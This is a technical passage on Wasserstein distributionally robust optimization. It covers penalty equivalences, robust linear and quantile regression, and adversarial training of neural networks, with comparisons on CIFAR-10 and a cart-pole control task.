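For an L-Lipschitz loss and r = 1, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula shows that the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus Lρ. The worst-case loss equals this bound if the loss is convex, L is its smallest Lipschitz constant, and the data may move anywhere in ℝᵈ. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so in the steepest direction it gets arbitrarily close to L far from the data. Moving a fraction ρ/t of the mass a distance t in that direction therefore adds nearly Lρ when t is large.

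If the loss depends on the predictors only through the prediction ⟨w, x⟩ and has slope at most ζ in that prediction, L is ζ‖w‖_*, the penalty that Li and colleagues used for training on corrupted data. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) shows that the classical regularized models are the special case in which changing an outcome or label has infinite transport cost. The radius sets the weight of the penalty, and the ground cost on the predictors sets its form.

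Least squares needs r ≥ 2. Suppose only the predictors can move, and let e_i be the error of a linear rule with coefficients θ on observation i. Moving x_i by t_i can raise |e_i| to at most |e_i| + t_i‖θ‖_*. For r = 2 the average of t_i² may not exceed ρ², and the adversary does best by making t_i proportional to |e_i|, just as in the example with z². The worst-case loss is

(√MSE + ρ‖θ‖_*)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. With an MSE of 1, ρ = 0.1 and ‖θ‖_* = 2, it is 1.44.

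The least-squares formula and the Lipschitz formula are cases of one rule. If ℓ = hʳ for a non-negative L-Lipschitz function h, the triangle inequality gives

worst-case loss ≤ ( (average loss)^(1/r) + Lρ )ʳ.

The two sides are equal if, from every data point, h keeps rising at its maximum slope in some direction, as the absolute error of a linear predictor does.

The equivalence with a penalty fails when the loss and the order r do not match. Take the loss max(0, z), whose Lipschitz constant is L = 1, with all the data at −1 and ρ = 0.1. For r = 1 the worst-case loss is 0.1, which equals Lρ. For r = 2 the adversary can move a share 0.01/t² of the mass by t, which gives an expected loss of 0.01(t − 1)/t². This is largest at t = 2, where it equals 0.0025, so a penalty of Lρ would be forty times too large. A penalty can also overstate the worst case when outcomes have a limited range, because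 the adversary cannot move mass far enough to reach the steepest part of the loss. If the transport cost of changing a label is finite, the worst case may consist partly of flipped labels, which a penalty on the coefficients alone may not capture.

### Linear regression and adversarial training

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extend the least-squares result to every order from 2 to ∞. They prove that the worst-case loss is the largest value of

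average of (|e_i| + t_i‖θ‖_*)²

over all budgets t_i ≥ 0 whose average r-th power is at most ρʳ. Each observation has its own budget, and the order determines how unequal the budgets can be. At r = ∞ every t_i equals ρ, which is adversarial training, where the adversary may move each input by up to a fixed distance.

Suppose the errors on four observations are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the MSE is 1, and let ρ = 0.1 and ‖θ‖_* = 1. For r = 2, the adversary moves only the fourth observation, by 0.2, which raises the loss to 2.2²/4 = 1.21. For r = ∞, the adversary moves every observation by 0.1, which raises the loss to 1.11.

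For r = 2 and the ℓ_∞ norm, the method is the square-root Lasso, which minimises √MSE + ρ‖θ‖_1. Its main advantage is that the analyst can set ρ without knowing the noise level σ, because the slope of √MSE at the true coefficients is a ratio with the noise in both the numerator and the denominator, so σ cancels. Stefansson and colleagues prove that ρ can be set without knowing σ for all orders from 2 to ∞. With normal noise, bounded predictors and ρ of order √(log d/n), the average squared error of the fitted values is at most of order 1/√n with high probability. This bound improves to order 1/n if the ground cost uses the ℓ_∞ norm and the predictors meet a standard condition that limits how nearly they duplicate each other.

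In simulations with orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the errors shrank at the predicted rates, like 1/n with ten independent predictors and like 1/√n with two correlated ones. The order had little effect on the error in either the theory or the simulations.

The radius makes more difference, and Stefansson and colleagues give exact thresholds for both extremes. Above one threshold, the best coefficients are all zero. For r = 2 and a single predictor, with predictor and outcome standardised, that threshold is the absolute value of their correlation, so a predictor with correlation 0.3 gets a coefficient of zero once ρ reaches 0.3. When there are more coefficients than observations and the predictors have full row rank, there is also a threshold below which the robust solution fits the training data perfectly, including the noise. It is then a perfect fit with the smallest ‖θ‖_*.

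### Quantile regression

Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean. For the α-quantile, it minimises the check loss, which equals α times the absolute error when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − α times the absolute error when it is below. The check loss is Lipschitz, so the W_1 result applies to it, but for r > 1 its linear growth does not match the order r of the Wasserstein distance.

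Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, found that an exact penalty returns once the analyst also optimises the intercept. When both predictors and outcomes can move, the lowest worst-case loss equals the minimum over θ and the intercept of

average check loss + C × ρ‖(θ, −1)‖_*,

where C depends only on α and r. The penalised problem gives the correct slopes θ for every r. For r > 1 its intercept needs a correction, which is also a multiple of ρ‖(θ, −1)‖_*. For the 90% quantile, the two multiples are as follows.

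| Order r | Penalty factor C | Correction to the intercept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.33 |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.8 |

Without predictors, ‖(θ, −1)‖_* is 1. An analyst who estimates the 90% quantile of blood pressure with ρ = 3 mmHg would report the sample quantile for r = 1, because the W_1 ball does not change the estimate, as with the median earlier. For r = 2, the analyst would add 4 mmHg to the sample quantile.

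For r = 2, the adversary moves the 10% of observations above the fitted quantile away from it by 3ρ, and the rest in the opposite direction by ρ/3. Raising the intercept limits the resulting increase in loss. This correction can also help on new data, because quantile regression tends to underestimate high quantiles when the sample is small relative to the number of predictors. In simulations, Zhang, Mao and Wang report lower out-of-sample losses than with regularized quantile regression over a wide range of settings.

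They also prove that, for r > 1, the check loss is, up to shifts and rescaling, the only convex loss for which the ball adds a constant times ρ after the analyst has optimised the intercept. Least squares does not contradict this, because its penalty is added to the root of the MSE, not to the MSE itself.

### Ranking classifiers by the wrong loss

In classification, the analyst usually cares about the error rate but trains with a smoother surrogate such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Le and colleagues asked whether the worst-case surrogate loss over a Wasserstein ball ranks classifiers the same way as the worst-case error rate when labels cannot change. They prove that the rankings agree for all datasets, radii and classifiers only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-or-1 error plus a number that may depend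 on the label. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the logistic loss do not meet this condition because they can give different values to correct predictions made with different confidence.

The disagreement can be almost total. Suppose there are three classes and every image in the dataset belongs to the first. Classifier A gives the three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for every image, and classifier B gives them 0.49, 0.51 and 0. Neither classifier's output depends on the image, so perturbing an image doesn't change the output.

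| Classifier | Worst-case error rate | Worst-case cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 1.08 |
| B | 100% | 0.71 |

Cross-entropy favours B at every radius. Le and colleagues prove that for any positive radius and any order r, there are data and two classifiers such that the first has a robust error lower than the second's by as close to 100 percentage points as we like, but a higher cross-entropy.

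The same condition on the loss is necessary for ordinary, unperturbed error rates, so the ball is not the cause. The theorem compares arbitrary pairs of classifiers, not the best model in a class, so it does not show that training with cross-entropy produces bad classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues compared one trained network with eight others. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the first network at every order they tested. Both figures are bounds, not exact values, because they come from a search for damaging distributions. They obtained the extreme reversals with trained networks only by centring the ball on a single, specially selected image. It is sensible to compare finished models by their robust accuracy, whatever loss was used to train them.

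### Implausible worst cases and over-cautious models

Critics object that the worst-case distribution may be unrealistic. The W_1 result for Lipschitz losses is open to this objection because the adversary may approach the worst case by giving a vanishing share of patients blood pressures in the billions.

Sometimes a much milder distribution also attains the worst-case expected loss. For a linear loss under W_1, a uniform shift of ρ does so. For quantile regression with α of at least one half, Zhang, Mao and Wang give a worst-case distribution under W_1 that moves only the observations on or above the fitted quantile, all by the same distance. If these are 10% of the data, each moves by 10ρ.

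When no mild distribution gives as high an expected loss, the analyst can restrict the outcomes to a realistic range or, as Gao and Kleywegt suggest, raise the order r. In the example with the loss max(0, z), going from r = 1 to r = 2 lowered the worst-case expected loss from 0.1 to 0.0025.

Gao and Kleywegt also argue that the alternatives to Wasserstein balls contain stranger distributions. They lowered the contrast of a photograph, as an imperfect camera might, and compared the histogram of its grey levels with those of the original and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the low-contrast histogram was 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so any KL ball around it that contains the original also contains the dark version. The W_1 distances were 30.7 and 84.0 grey levels, so a Wasserstein ball can include the original and exclude the dark version.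 The example favours the Wasserstein ball because lowering the contrast moves grey levels a short way. A change in the proportions of tissue types, as in the earlier example, favours the KL ball. A W_1 ball of radius 30.7 is very large on a scale of 256 levels, and contains the histogram produced by brightening every pixel by 30 levels where the scale allows.

Another criticism is that the models are too cautious even when each perturbation is plausible. In least squares, the adversary moves each predictor in the direction that increases the prediction error, by an amount proportional to that error. Noise from a faulty instrument doesn't depend on the prediction errors. For one predictor with coefficient 2 and an MSE of 1, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected loss to 1.04, while the adversary raises it to 1.44. In the standardised example with correlation 0.3,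 the best coefficient under independent noise with standard deviation 0.3 is 0.3/1.09 ≈ 0.28, while the robust coefficient is 0. An analyst who expects only random measurement error will therefore do better to model that error than to use a ball of the same size.

Much of the over-caution comes from the radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reply that a radius of order n^(−1/2) is enough if the hypotheses are bounded, which agrees with the earlier results on smaller radii.

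They also compute a worst-case distribution for any fixed linear model by solving a convex programme, and propose using it for stress tests. An analyst can inspect the data points in this distribution. If a blood pressure of 120 has become 12,000, the ground cost is too low for large moves or the set of permitted outcomes is too wide. The analyst can correct either before training the final model.

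## Training neural networks against Wasserstein perturbations

For linear models, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball can be computed with a formula or a convex programme. The dual formula also holds for neural networks, but each score is then the maximum of a function of thousands of variables with many local maxima, and the analyst would still have to search over λ. Researchers therefore usually fix λ in advance. With r = 2 and the Euclidean norm, they train the network to minimise the average score against an adversary who may move each training point anywhere, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved.

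This penalised form does not specify a radius, but it implies one. If the best destinations lie at a root-mean-square distance of ρ from the data, the average score plus λρ² is the worst-case loss over the W_2 ball of radius ρ. In the earlier squared-loss example, with λ = 11 and ρ = 0.1, the average score is 1.1, and adding 11 × 0.01 gives the worst-case loss of 1.21. The implied radius depends on the network, so it changes during training, and two methods with the same λ may train against perturbations of different sizes.

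### A cap instead of a price

Adversarial training is more common. It replaces the penalty on movement with the W_∞ cap on how far each point can move. In each training step, the algorithm moves every image in the batch several steps up the gradient of the loss, pulling it back to within ρ of its starting point whenever it goes farther. It then updates the network on the moved images. This inner search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. Researchers also use it to attack trained models.

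An adversary with a fixed distance limit can move every image by that distance. If the adversary is instead penalized by λ times the squared distance, it moves an image further only while the added loss exceeds the added penalty. At the best destination, the slope of the loss equals 2λ times the distance moved, so no image moves further than the steepest slope of the loss divided by 2λ.

The W_∞ ball lies inside the W_2 ball of the same radius. For any network and any λ, therefore,

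loss under the best capped attack ≤ worst-case loss over the W_2 ball ≤ λρ² + average score.

If the average score is exact, the right-hand side certifies the network against capped attacks on the images in question.

### When gradient ascent finds the best perturbation

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives an early method for computing the score exactly when λ is large enough. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance moved. The loss then curves upwards by at most β in any direction, and subtracting the penalty lowers this curvature by 2λ. If λ > β/2, the result is strictly concave, so gradient ascent from the data point reaches its single peak.

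Each training step takes a data point, finds the perturbation that maximises the penalised loss, and updates the network with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed point. Sinha and colleagues prove that this approaches a stationary point of the penalised problem at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems. The proof requires smooth activation functions. With the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

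They also extend the certificate from the training data to the distribution P that generated them. With high probability, for all radii ρ at once, the worst-case loss over the ball of radius ρ around P is at most λρ² plus the average training score plus a term of order 1/√n. They concede that the last term may be too large for security-critical uses.

"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" compares its method with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under small PGD attacks, the paper's method did as well as or better than the others, but it did worse under large ones. It took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

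The weakness against large attacks follows from the condition on λ. If λ exceeds β/2, no image moves further than the loss's steepest slope divided by β. For a loss with a slope of at most 10 and β = 1,000, that is 0.01, while the standard Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10 moves images by up to 0.5. A λ large enough to guarantee concavity therefore leaves the images almost unchanged, and training is nearly the same as ordinary training. The condition is also hard to check for a large network. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that computing even the steepest slope is NP-hard, and that upper bounds for standard architectures reach the order of a million.

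### Crossing pairs and wasted transport

At lower prices, the ascent can end at a poor peak. Finding the best one is intractable, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove something about it. Let T send each data point to its best destination. Since T(z_i) is at least as good for z_i as the destination of any other point z_j,

ℓ(T(z_i)) − λ‖T(z_i) − z_i‖² ≥ ℓ(T(z_j)) − λ‖T(z_j) − z_i‖².

If we permute the destinations among the points and add up these inequalities, the same losses appear on both sides and cancel. Therefore no permutation lowers the total squared distance, which means the best adversary's map is cyclically monotone. Unlike Brenier's theorem, this result doesn't require a density, and it holds for a loss of any shape. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be optimal, because leaving every point in place is also cyclically monotone.

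The Monge gap measures how badly a map T violates the condition:

average of ‖T(z_i) − z_i‖² − W_2² between the data and the moved data.

If an adversary has Monge gap M, its average score is at least λM below the best possible, because an optimal matching to the same destinations gives the same average loss and lowers the transport penalty by λM.

In the two-point example, the loss has a peak of height 200 at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2), both wide horizontally and narrow vertically. The data points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and λ is 3. Gradient ascent moves the first point to (2.17, 1.98), on the slope of the lower peak, and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), on the slope of the higher one. The inner product of the difference between the starting points and the difference between the destinations is −4.32, so swapping the destinations would lower the transport cost, and the Monge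 gap is 4.32. The table compares the adversary's options.

| Destinations | Average loss | Average squared distance | Average loss minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate ascents | 313.7 | 18.3 | 258.8 |
| Same destinations, swapped | 313.7 | 14.0 | 271.7 |
| Both points go to (−3.96, −2.00) | 468.5 | 21.7 | 403.5 |
| Best destination for each point | 476.4 | 23.7 | 405.5 |

Swapping gains about 13, which is λ times the Monge gap. Sending both points to the higher peak gains eleven times as much, so the Monge gap accounts for only a small part of the adversary's error in this example.

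A poor adversary can also stop training altogether. Suppose the model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and its loss is θ(ℓ − 313.7), where ℓ is the two-peaked loss. Starting at θ = 1, the separate ascents give an average gradient of zero, so θ never changes. The best adversary raises the average of ℓ to 476.4, which would push θ down.

When the data are single numbers, gradient ascent with small enough steps keeps the points in their original order. If two points met, the slope of the loss would be the same for both, and the penalties would pull each one back towards its own starting point, so they would separate in the same order as before.

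### Reassigning destinations across a batch

The first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets the data points in a batch share what their ascents have found. It keeps a pool with one candidate destination per data point, which at the start is the data point itself, and repeats two steps for several rounds:

- give each data point the candidate in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty for that point, even if other points receive the same one,
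- improve each point's candidate by several steps of gradient ascent.

A final reassignment follows the last round. By the same cancelling argument as before, the resulting map is cyclically monotone on the batch.

In the two-point example, the first reassignment solves the problem. The point (−1, 1) has a loss of 34 if it stays. If it moves to the other data point, its loss is 86 minus a penalty of 24, or 62. Both ascents then start from (1, −1) and climb the higher peak.

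Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for any transport penalty, the method comes within a given tolerance of the best adversary with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. The result holds because in a large enough batch, most points' best destinations have another data point nearby. The proof requires the data distribution to have positive density everywhere and the batch to grow exponentially with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, halving the tolerance multiplies the batch size in their guarantee by about 10⁴⁶². With realistic batches, the method can do worse than separate ascents, because the first reassignment may move a point away from a good nearby peak.

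### Maps that cannot cross

The second remedy replaces the separate searches with one function that maps every possible data point to its destination. By Rockafellar's theorem, the gradient of a convex function is cyclically monotone, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues train a neural network that is convex in its input and use its gradient as the adversary's map.

In an input-convex network, the weights between layers are positive, the weights directly from the input to a layer can have either sign, and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. Each layer's output is therefore convex in the input, because a positive combination of convex functions is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function applied to a convex function. The last layer adds a convex quadratic function whose main part has a chosen rank, which is the number of independent directions it can act on.

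For each batch, the algorithm first takes several gradient steps on the convex network to raise the average loss minus penalty, then moves the batch with the resulting map and takes one step on the model. The map starts close to the identity. It can be applied to images outside the batch, whereas reassignment gives destinations only for the points in the batch.

### Entropy in place of a search: Sinkhorn DRO

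A third approach avoids the search for a peak. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy penalty to the transport cost, as the Sinkhorn algorithm does for couplings. Their penalty is η times the KL divergence of the coupling from the product of P̂ and a reference measure ν, for which we take ordinary volume. The dual formula keeps its form, but the score becomes a soft maximum,

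λη × log ∫ exp( (ℓ(z) − λ‖z − z_i‖²)/(λη) ) dz,

which approaches the ordinary score as η goes to zero.

Wang and colleagues also show that the problem amounts to reweighting blurred data. Each data point is replaced by a normal cloud around it, with variance η/2 in every coordinate. The adversary may reweight each cloud, as long as η times the average KL divergence from the original clouds is at most b, the part of the radius left after accounting for the blur. If b is 0, the model trains on data with added noise.

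For the squared loss on readings with average square 1, take η = 0.02 (noise with standard deviation 0.1) and b = 0.01. The adversary replaces each reading x with a normal distribution that has mean 1.1x and standard deviation about 0.105. The worst-case loss is 1.22, compared with 1.21 for the W_2 ball of radius 0.1 and 1.01 for the noise alone.

The worst-case distribution therefore has a density, whereas the Wasserstein worst case needs at most n + 1 support points. Wang and colleagues consider a density more realistic for continuous data. Under this penalty, the empirical distribution is infinitely far from itself, so the ambiguity set excludes its own centre.

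For convex training problems, their algorithm needs as many samples as ordinary training, up to logarithmic factors. It estimates the soft maximum by sampling from the clouds, which introduces a bias because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. More samples per data point reduce the bias but take more computation. In inventory, portfolio and classification problems, they report better results on new data than with ordinary training, Wasserstein DRO and KL-based DRO. They also report shorter computing times.

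This method is harder to use in high dimension. The blur alone moves a point by about √(dη/2), which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image at η = 0.02. Keeping that distance to 0.5 would require η to be about 0.00016, which would make the soft maximum nearly as hard to estimate as the ordinary one. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replaces the dual with algorithms that sample directly from the worst-case distribution, so training also yields scenarios for stress tests. Many earlier analyses of the dual methods had to assume a bounded loss.

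### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all these methods on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on clean images for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then with each method for 50 more epochs. The penalty λ was 30, and the cap for adversarial training was 0.5. The adversary could change pixels but not labels.

They attacked the trained networks with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. AutoAttack is a suite of attacks, one of which uses no gradients, so a network cannot appear robust just because its gradients are uninformative. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of natural photographs of the same ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C contains test images with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

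| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | not given |
| Adversarial (capped) | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Separate ascents | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 49.61 | 80.20 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Interacting particles | 91.03 | 50.37 | 81.24 | 81.10 | 6,396 |
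| Unconstrained network map | 89.46 | 44.27 | 80.01 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
| Ascent with reassignment | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Input-convex map | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

"Interacting particles" is another sampling method for the entropy-penalised problem, and the unconstrained map is an ordinary network in place of the input-convex one.

Both new methods beat every other robust method in all four accuracy columns. The input-convex map's accuracy was only 0.40 points lower under AutoAttack than under a plain PGD attack, compared with 3.55 points lower for separate ascents, so its robustness is unlikely to be due to uninformative gradients. Sinkhorn DRO was within a point of separate ascents under AutoAttack but took almost five times as long.

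Robust training still lowered accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10.1, ordinary training beat the best robust method by 4.6 points. On corrupted images, ordinary training was ahead at the two mildest levels, but the new methods overtook it on more severe corruption. At the highest level, reassignment reached 74.51% accuracy, compared with 68.41% for ordinary training.

The paper's main text gives the times as total training times, while its appendix gives them as times per epoch. Either way, the input-convex map took about six times as long as adversarial training. Separate ascents took a third as long as the map, although the paper describes the map as faster than every other DRO baseline.

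All the scores are low for the field. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack with the same budget, lists a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training at about 69%, and several larger networks trained on extra or generated images at more than 80%. The ResNet-50 is larger than the network tested here, and the short adversarial phase after clean training may explain part of the difference. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that they did not aim for a state-of-the-art pipeline and that their methods can be combined with stronger techniques. They did not test this, so the gain of 7.45 points over adversarial training may shrink against a stronger baseline.

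### Where the gains come from

Cyclical monotonicity probably explains little of the improvement on images, because images are far apart compared with how far the adversary moves them. If every two images in a batch are more than twice as far apart as the adversary moves them, reassigning destinations cannot lower the total squared distance, so separate ascents are already cyclically monotone on the batch. Two images whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 are 5.5 apart, while the attack moves an image by at most 0.5. The penalty for sending one image to the other's destination would be at least 30 × 5² = 750, far more than the loss could plausibly rise.

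The reported Monge gaps are tiny, 0.0008 for separate ascents and 0.0000001 for the input-convex map, but they are estimates based on the Sinkhorn approximation. One of the estimates for the control task below is negative, which is impossible for a true Monge gap.

Fixed labels cause a further problem, because the proof that the best adversary never crosses pairs assumes that a destination has the same loss for every point sent there. In classification the loss also depends on the label, so the proof covers only images of the same class. For example, if the reading 0 has a loss of 1.2z, the reading 1 has a loss of −1.2z, and λ is 1, the best adversary moves 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 0.4, so the pairs cross. Adversaries often do this, because they push each class towards the other. Judging by its parameter count, the input-convex network in the CIFAR-10 experiment takes the 3,072 pixel values but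 not the label, so its map cannot make such moves.

A better inner search more likely explains the success of reassignment. In a small regression test with one uncertain number, where separate ascents cannot cross, reassignment still gave lower test losses with the same number of ascent steps. On CIFAR-10, reassignment also used 30 ascent steps per batch instead of 20, and a different step-size rule.

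For the input-convex map, the rank of the quadratic part mattered most. With a small network, raising the rank from 16 to 512 raised accuracy under PGD from 47.56% to 58.11%. A much larger network with rank 512 reached only 58.46% and took 76% longer. The quadratic part applies the same matrix to every image, and it accounted for most of the output in the two low-rank maps that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured. This suggests that the learned adversary is close to a single linear transformation of all images.

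The map's perturbations also lower the accuracy of other networks. On 9,085 test images, the network trained against the map classified 74.29% correctly after the perturbation. The accuracy of four other ResNets fell from 90–98% to 42–52%, and that of four vision transformers, which have a different architecture, fell from 78–92% to 49–57%.

A run that gradually lowered the transport penalty from 60 to 30 during training reached 58.92% AutoAttack accuracy, higher than the run with a fixed penalty. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the schedule, because the paper reports a rank of 128 for this run and 512 for the fixed-penalty run.

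### Balancing a pole

The theory fits a control task better, because the task has only two uncertain numbers and no labels. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the adversary changes the pole's mass and length. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues drew the training values of mass and length uniformly from a range for each. They measured the average number of steps the pole stayed up over 1,000 trials, with a maximum of 1,000 steps per trial. The heavy and short poles and the stronger gravity are outside the training conditions. The table shows results for λ = 1.

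| Training method | Nominal | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Adversarial (capped) | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| Separate ascents | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 246 | 216 | 177 | 183 |
| Interacting particles | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Ascent with reassignment | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
| Input-convex map | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

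The top two methods kept the same order at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, although at λ = 0.1 reassignment led the interacting particles by only 516 steps to 507 in nominal conditions. Sinkhorn DRO did worse than separate ascents at all three values of λ.

The controller from ordinary training kept the pole up for only 186 steps even in nominal conditions, so the controllers were far from fully trained. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster learning, perhaps because the adversary supplies more varied poles. The reported standard errors measure variation between trials of one trained controller, but results can vary much more between training runs.

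Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues name computing time as the main limitation. Reassignment compares every data point in the batch with every candidate in each round, which is 65,536 comparisons for a batch of 256. The input-convex map requires training a second network alongside the first.
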